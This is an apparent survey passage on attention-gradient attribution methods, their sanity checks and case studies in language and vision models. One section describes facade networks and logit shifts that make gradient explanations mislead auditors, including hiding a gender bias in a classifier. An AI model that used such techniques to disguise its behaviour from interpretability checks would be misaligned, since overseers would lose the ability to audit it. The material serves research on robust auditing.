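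Binder and colleagues give several reasons for the disagreement. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomization test because it has nothing in common with the next map of pure noise. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass. Randomization also leaves part of the model's behavior intact. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a network with skip connections, which carry information past a layer, the logits stayed strongly related to the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too. In transformers, the residual stream carries information past layers in the same way, so the objection applies there as well.

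Large activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are random. If two groups have the same number of activations, but those in the first are ten times as large, and random weights give the first group a positive total, the second has only about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding that total. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but a larger change in the map doesn't mean the method is better.

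The training task matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to identify each one. On these tasks, both ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation may therefore have failed earlier partly because the images had only one object to highlight.

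### Randomization tests on transformers

*Playing the Network Backward* tests the Chefer rule, which combines positive products of attention and gradient across layers. The test compares maps from a trained ViT-B/16 with maps from a randomized copy on 565 images. The table shows the rank correlation between the maps' absolute scores, alongside the results of a removal test on the trained model. Lower is usually taken as better in both columns, although the target for the correlation is zero.

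| Scoring method | Similarity after randomization | Output while removing top pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.003 | 8.08 |
| Chefer rule | −0.009 | 7.62 |
| LRP-γ | 0.027 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 | 6.43 |
| αβ-LRP | 0.454 | 6.97 |

LRP-γ and αβ-LRP are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation that treat positive and negative contributions differently. The Chefer rule clearly depends on what the model has learned. But the plain gradient passes the test just as easily and has the worst removal score. The αβ-LRP explanations change the least when the model is altered, yet they beat both the Chefer rule and the plain gradient at removal. Binder and colleagues would predict this pattern.

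The randomized copy kept its trained query, key and value projections, so the test did not randomize attention completely. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomized the linear layers of the attention modules in another vision transformer. The paper's own attention-based map broke down, although the evidence is a set of example images.

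The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a small vision transformer, tested a gradient-weighted version of attention rollout. Its maps from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of nearly 1, although its ranking of patches got noticeably worse. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) rank three patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

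Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, tested input gradients in networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the highest-scoring location changed the next stop in 47% of steps in a trained network with an attention encoder, and in 27% of steps in a randomized copy. For two networks with graph-based encoders, the rates were 47% to 49% when trained and 12% to 14% when randomized. Afifi concludes that part of the attention network's saliency comes from its architecture. The random attention network's choices may instead have been nearly tied, so that small changes could flip them. The alteration lowered the log probability of its chosen stop by only 0.01, compared with 6.18 in the trained network.

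### Adding the same function to every logit

A model's logits can change a great deal without any change in its probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function h(x) of the input to the logit f_i(x) of every class:

new probability of i = exp(f_i + h) / Σ_k exp(f_k + h) = exp(f_i) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

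new gradient of logit i = ∇f_i + ∇h

Adding the same function h to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(h) cancels, but it adds ∇h to each logit's gradient. Since h can be any differentiable function, the gradient of a single logit can be made to highlight anything. The gradient of a logit difference stays the same, because (f_i + h) − (f_j + h) = f_i − f_j for every input.

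Srinivas and Fleuret discuss input gradients, but the same algebra holds if h depends on attention weights. For example, a head might have weights of 0.6 on "Colosseum" and 0.3 on "The". The gradients with respect to these weights are 3 and 0.1 for the "Rome" logit, and −1 and 0 for the "Paris" logit. We then add ten times the weight on "The" to every logit.

| Output z | Product for "Colosseum" | Product for "The" |
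|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Rome", original | 1.8 | 0.03 |
| Logit of "Rome", altered | 1.8 | 3.03 |
| Logit difference, original or altered | 2.4 | 0.03 |

"The" now looks like the main reason for "Rome", even though it raises every other token's logit by the same amount. This is a strong reason to use a logit difference or a probability when someone else may have altered the model.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered VGG19, an image classifier, in this way. It computed heatmaps from gradients at the last convolutional layer, which are internal gradients like those used in gradient times attention. After the alteration, heatmaps for the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image whatever the predicted class, while heatmaps for the probabilities did not change.

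Some other changes that preserve the function affect only the gradients of a model's learned parameters. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) studies these gradients and tests whether conclusions about pruning, for example, still hold after such a change. At least one of these changes does not affect gradient times attention. Doubling a head's value vectors and halving its output matrix keeps the head's contribution to the residual stream the same. It also halves u, the gradient with respect to the head's output, so the gradient of the attention weight, u · V_j, does not change.

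### A second network that dominates the gradients

Using a logit difference offers no protection if an attacker can make its gradient steep without changing its value much. Srinivas and Fleuret give the simple example of adding ε sin(mx) to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, this changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by up to 10.

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) did something similar with a trained network. They began with BERT models for sentiment, inference and question answering, then trained a smaller transformer, called a facade, to give every answer the same probability while having large gradients at chosen words. These were the first word of the text in some versions and stop words such as "the" and "of" in others.

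Wang and colleagues merged the two models by placing the networks side by side in every layer and adding their outputs. The facade's output is nearly uniform, so the original network determines the predictions, but the facade dominates the gradients. The merged model is the size of BERT-large and runs on the same code. They suggest hiding the merge by shuffling the rows and columns of the weight matrices and adding a little noise, but they didn't study how well this works.

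Sentiment accuracy was 92.7% before merging and 92.8% or 92.2% afterward, depending on the facade. The merged models' predictions matched the originals' on 99% of sentiment examples and 98% of inference examples. The largest loss was in question answering, where the stop-word facade lowered exact matches from 77.0% to 73.4%.

The attribution method was gradient times input on the token embeddings, with absolute values. The table shows how often the top-scoring word was one of the facade's targets.

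| Task and target | Gradient times input, original | Gradient times input, merged | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, first word | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Inference, first word | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Question answering, first word | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Sentiment, stop words | 13.9% | 97.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
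| Inference, stop words | 5.1% | 79.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Question answering, stop words | 12.1% | 40.8% | 7.9% | 13.6% |

Wang and colleagues took gradients of the loss, but the sentiment results also hold for gradients of a logit difference. With two classes, the loss depends only on the difference between the two logits, so its gradient is the gradient of that difference times a factor that is the same for every word. The factor cancels when the scores are scaled to sum to 1, as they were here.

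The attack mostly failed against integrated gradients because the facade's output hardly changes along the path from the baseline to the input, so its steep slopes tend to cancel. But when Wang and colleagues trained the original sentiment model to have small gradients before merging it with the first-word facade, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of examples.

They also used a facade to hide a bias. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. In the original model, gendered pronouns scored 15% above the average word. After they merged the facade into the model, the pronouns scored 56% below average, while accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.5%. Integrated gradients still gave the pronouns scores well above average.

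These experiments did not test attention gradients, but the design suggests that attention gradients would be harder to manipulate, at least when each connection is examined separately. Because the two networks exchange no information before their outputs are added, the facade does not affect the weight gradients of the original heads if z is a logit difference. But the facade has its own heads, whose gradients may be very large, so a sum over all heads could still highlight the wrong words. Removing the facade's heads might reveal the problem, since the facade contributes almost nothing to the predictions.

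### Deliberate and ordinary failures

Wang and colleagues call their method a worst-case stress test. It proves that a developer can build a model with misleading gradients, but doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces one. In preliminary experiments, they tried training a single language model to have misleading gradients, and its accuracy dropped noticeably. More recently, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reported that attackers can steer the explanation maps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without changing its predictions. The paper also doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces misleading maps.

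The logit shift could arise without an attacker. Training usually minimizes a loss that depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly constrain a shift added equally to all the logits. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could produce models with the same probabilities near an input but very different logit gradients. They do not measure how often this happens.

Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the logit gradients of ordinary classifiers look sensible if such gradients can be arbitrary. They hypothesized that a logit also reflects how typical an image is of its class, so its gradient picks up the structure of real images. They trained image classifiers with extra loss terms that strengthened or weakened this relationship, then replaced the pixels whose input gradients were smallest and measured accuracy. By this test, the strengthened models had better gradient maps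 than an ordinary model, and the weakened model had worse ones.

The strengthened models' gradients even did better than the ordinary model's own gradients at finding pixels the ordinary model didn't need, which is strange for a test of faithfulness. Perhaps smoother maps are better at finding background that most classifiers ignore. The training changes also lowered accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% in the main strengthened model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against explanations based on logit gradients, but their shift argument only rules out relying on single logits.

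Evidence that gradients mislead in ordinary models has to come from models that nobody altered to test or mislead gradients. Examples include the components that attribution patching missed in Pythia and GPT-2. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that gradient attribution systematically misjudged components in 19 four-layer transformers trained to reverse or sort short sequences. It names redundancy as the cause and warns that pruning by gradient may remove the parts responsible for generalization. These models are tiny, and the study kept only those that were partly successful on longer sequences, so the problem may be much larger or smaller in large language models.

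A researcher who trained the model can usually rule out a facade but still has to check for ordinary errors. An auditor examining another developer's model can't rule out either problem. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible, including some that don't use gradients, such as LIME, though attackers can fool LIME too.

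## Case studies that trace information through language models

Researchers use gradient times attention mostly on ordinary models, to trace how information moves from one part of a text to another. The scores suggest which connections matter, and researchers may later test this by changing the model's attention or activations.

### Names in GPT-2 Small

Nanda tried gradient times attention on GPT-2 Small and the indirect object identification task described earlier, with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Earlier researchers had used interventions to find many of the heads involved, so Nanda had a known answer to compare with. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred. Others, called S-inhibition heads, carry this information to the final position. There, name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary"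 to the output.

When Nanda ranked heads by their largest absolute product of gradient and attention, many of the known heads appeared immediately, along with the connections they use. Connections to irrelevant words dropped out despite their high attention because their gradients were low.

The S-inhibition heads can get credit too, because the gradient includes their effect on where the name movers attend.

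The evidence that these heads do the task comes from the earlier interventions. The match is an informal check on the score, since Nanda doesn't report how many known heads the score missed or how many irrelevant ones it ranked highly. Nanda calls the technique "pretty janky" but insightful.

Nanda suspects that the scores also included heads that only recognize that a name comes next. A comparison with a prompt in which "Mary" gives the bag would exclude these heads. Taking the logit difference between the two names excludes only some of them. It removes connections that raise both names' logits equally, but keeps those that switch on the copying of names, because they raise the logit for "Mary" more than the logit for "John".

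Using a contrasting prompt can also hide heads that matter. Previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one, behave alike in both prompts, so they don't show up in Nanda's patching results. The circuit still depends on them because they supply information to the induction heads that help detect the repeated name. A score computed from a single prompt can detect these previous-token heads.

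### Label words as anchors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used the score in *Label Words are Anchors* to study in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might contain a positive and a negative movie review, each followed by its label, and then a new, unlabeled review. They mainly tested GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, on four classification tasks with one example per class.

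For each connection in a layer, they added up the absolute products over all heads:

I_ij = Σ_h |s_ij × dL/ds_ij|

where L is the loss on the correct label. They then averaged these scores over three groups of connections: those from earlier words to label words, those from label words to the final position, and all the rest. The first group had high scores in the early layers, and the second dominated in the deep layers. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that label words first gather information from their examples, and that the final position later reads the answer from the label words.

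The architecture itself would produce part of this pattern. In the last layer, only the vector at the final position affects the prediction, so every connection into a label word has a zero gradient, whatever the model has learned. The same is true of most connections in the third group. A movie review prompt had about 37 tokens, so each head has more than 600 connections in that group, and only about 34 lead to the final position. The zeros therefore shrink the average for ordinary words by a factor of nearly 20, while the average for label words covers two connections, neither of which is forced to zero. It would be fairer to compare how much information reaches the final position from label words and from other words.

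The blocking experiments are better evidence. Wang and colleagues zeroed the attention from label words to all earlier positions, five layers at a time. They measured how often the model predicted the same label as before, and how much its five most likely next words overlapped with the original five. The table shows averages over the four tasks and includes GPT-J, a larger model.

| Model | Blocked layers | Same label | Overlap of top five words |
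|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | First five | 44.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT2-XL | Last five | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-J | First five | 62.1% | 53.8% |
| GPT-J | Last five | 99.0% | 97.8% |

Labels chosen at random would agree about 29% of the time, so blocking the first five layers of GPT2-XL removed most of the agreement. Blocking can also damage the model's predictions without changing the label. After blocking, the model still labeled one news article "World", but its most likely next words changed from topics such as "World" and "Technology" to a line break, "The" and "A".

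The tiny effect in the last five layers is expected, because information that reaches a label word that late has few layers left to reach the final position. As a more useful control, Wang and colleagues blocked randomly chosen non-label words in the early layers, which did less damage than blocking label words. The result also held in LLaMA-33B when they replaced the labels with "A" and "B", so it doesn't depend on the meaning of the label words. These interventions support the claim that label words gather information in early layers.

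The evidence for the second half of the hypothesis is more mixed. In deep layers, the final position's attention to each label word predicted the model's answer with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this is a correlation, and the measurement used attention weights without gradients.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a compression experiment. They replaced the examples with the stored internal vectors of only the label words and formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". GPT-J then chose the same label as with the full prompt 89% of the time. When they used vectors from random non-label words in place of the label words, the figure was 49% on average and 71% for the best of 20 random sets. Label words seem to hold much of the information the model needs, although their vectors didn't work without those of the formatting words.

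Learning a multiplier for the final position's attention to each label word raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. Changing these connections can therefore improve the answers. The result is weaker evidence of how the original model reached its answers, because the multipliers came from extra training.

Later studies reuse the score, but not always in the same form. *METER* (2026), which tests causal reasoning in language models, also takes absolute values before adding up the heads. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) cites the same source but adds up the heads before taking the absolute value. If two heads have products of 0.3 and −0.3, the first method gives 0.6, the total size of their effects, while the second gives 0, the size of their net effect. Neither method shows whether a connection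 helped or hurt.

### Frozen attention patterns

A score for a connection doesn't explain why the head attended there. Nanda points out that about a sixth of a transformer's parameters help decide where to move information. For a name mover, choosing "Mary" over "John" is harder than copying the name.

The same gap affected the attribution graphs that Anthropic developed to trace computations in its Claude models. Each node in a graph is a feature, a direction in the model's activations that responds to something recognizable, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. The links show how much one feature influences another in a later layer. To calculate these influences, the researchers treat the attention weights as constants, which makes each head linear apart from normalization.

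In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example where this isn't enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong link from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the output "Sally". The link is correct but not very helpful, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

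Their solution, called QK attribution, divides each attention score among pairs of features. This is possible because queries and keys are both linear functions of the residual stream. If q_m is the part of the query that comes from feature m at the reading position, and k_n is the part of the key that comes from feature n at the source position, then

a_ij = Σ_m Σ_n (q_m · k_n) / √d

The sum also includes bias terms and an error term for whatever the features fail to capture, so it equals the attention score exactly.

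In a variant of the prompt, the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary". Two kinds of pairs of query and key features contributed strongly to the attention score. A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. The cross terms between the two kinds were weak. In an invented example, the matching pairs might contribute 3.0 and 1.5 and the cross terms 0.1 and −0.1, for a total score of 4.5.

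Gradient times input would give the query features a total of 4.5 and the key features another 4.5, which is the double counting Edin and colleagues describe. QK attribution avoids this by assigning credit to pairs of query and key features.

To find which heads carry a link between two features, Kamath and colleagues calculate a "head loading", which is the attention weight multiplied by how much the source feature would add to the target feature per unit of attention. This is gradient times attention, with the target feature as the output and only the source feature's part of the value vector included. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they compute features at every layer and only link adjacent layers. Links through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

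### Testing why a head attended

In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads. They suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these heads used them to compute attention. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally", which supports the claim that these features direct the heads' attention.

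They suspect that they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many. The loadings describe the original run, so we can't tell from them which heads would take over.

In another example, Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features on "banana" that led to the answer varied somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The head loadings showed that different heads carried the information. Concordance heads, as Kamath and colleagues call them, attend to "banana" when the color fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the color doesn't fit. In the QK attributions, the pair of yellow and banana features raised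 the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered those of the discordance heads, and the pair of red and banana features did the reverse.

To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The researchers used loadings and attributions to choose which heads and features to change, but the evidence that these heads and features control the answer comes from the intervention.

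QK attribution explains attention scores, not attention weights, which also depend on the scores of competing words. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for those words too, but they have to search for the important ones by hand. They also left out the effect of word order. In a multiple-choice example, they found "correct answer" features that guide attention to the right option, and moving these features to another option changed the answer. They couldn't fully trace where the features came from because the error terms hid the inputs from other words.

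### Hallucinations in vision-language models

Several studies apply attention gradients to models that work with images as well as text. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) uses positive products of attention and gradient to explain models that control robots. Its rule for combining layers favors later ones, so an explanation that emphasizes late layers may partly reflect that rule. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) uses attention gradients to study attention sinks, and argues that removing the most attended tokens can't distinguish sinks from meaningful parts of an image.

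Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, looked for signs that a model is about to describe something that isn't in the image. They took the absolute value of attention times gradient, averaged it over heads and scaled each layer's scores to a fixed total size. The words a model had just written tended to have high scores when its next word was correct and low scores when it hallucinated, although the attention weights looked similar in both cases.

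They then tried two changes. The first rejects a candidate word if the scores of the preceding words are too low, and the second increases attention to recent words by 15% or 20%. The table shows the percentage of image descriptions that mention an object not in the image.

| Change | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 25.0 |
| More attention to recent words | 38.4 | 23.5 |
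| Rejecting low-scoring candidates | 36.5 | 20.5 |
| Both | 35.6 | 19.3 |

Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that they establish a direct causal link between low scores and hallucination, but in their conclusion they say only that the two frequently correlate. The second wording fits the evidence better. Rejecting low-scoring candidates shows that the score is useful for choosing words, but whatever causes the hallucination could also cause the low score. Their ablation doesn't compare rejecting candidates by score with rejecting equally many at random or by probability. Increasing attention does intervene on the connections, but it helped much less in Qwen2-VL. Doubling the attention to recent words made both models worse than leaving them unchanged, even when combined with rejection.

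A single prompt provides no contrast, so Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, compute the gradients twice, once normally and once with the image's keys and values set to zero in the layers they score. The difference is meant to show how much the model's use of the instruction depends on the image.

The formula appears to count attention twice. It takes the gradient with respect to a multiplier on each attention weight, which already equals the weight times its gradient, and then multiplies by the attention weight again. Suppose one connection has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, and another has a weight of 0.05 and a gradient of 10. Gradient times attention is 0.5 for both, but multiplying by the weight again gives 0.25 and 0.025. The score therefore favors connections with high attention.

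In 500 image descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score was highest for the first word and then fell quickly, while hallucinations became more common. The length of the description could explain part of this. Hu and colleagues scale the scores for each new word to a fixed total size, and every earlier word in the description is another position that shares this total. The average for the instruction can therefore fall just because the description gets longer, and hallucinations may become more common later in a description for other reasons. The score of Zhang and colleagues has a similar problem, though they reduce it with a threshold that compares each candidate with recent words.

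Hu and colleagues used their score to decide when to replace a word. Their full method also strengthens information about the image and instruction before the model starts writing, and it uses the model's uncertainty, not the score, to decide where. The full method reduced the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated by an average of 35% in two models, but this doesn't show how much the score contributed.

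The two groups also explain hallucinations differently. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to weak links to the words just written, and found that scores for the user's prompt did not significantly affect accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute them to a weak link between the instruction and the image. Both groups reduced hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5, so a successful fix isn't enough to show that the explanation behind it is correct.

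### Errors in long reasoning

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, applied the score to models that write out their reasoning before answering. They averaged the absolute products of gradient and attention within each pair of reasoning steps to map which steps influence which. In early layers, wrong solutions depended mostly on the current step and its neighbors, and less on the question. In deep layers, the final answer in wrong solutions lost its connection to earlier steps faster than in correct ones.

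Xu and colleagues then changed the models in two ways. In early layers, they kept attention to the question and earlier steps above a minimum. In deep layers, they added the previous step's average value vector at the start of each new step. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 66.7% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a gain of about three and a half problems. For GPT-OSS-20B, each change alone raised accuracy from 62.0% to about 64%, and the two together raised it to 69.2%.

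Changing only the first and last quarters of the layers gave the largest improvement, as the maps had suggested. Extending the changes to all layers of the DeepSeek model, with each method applied to half of them, gave 62.3%. This is some evidence for the diagnosis, but neither change uses gradients while the model is running, so a map of attention weights might have led to the same fix.

The maps also looked better after the changes, partly because attention is a factor in the score. Forcing a model to attend more to the question therefore tends to raise the question's score even if the extra attention does nothing useful. The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence, but Xu and colleagues still describe the causal link between the patterns and that gain as suggestive, not proved.
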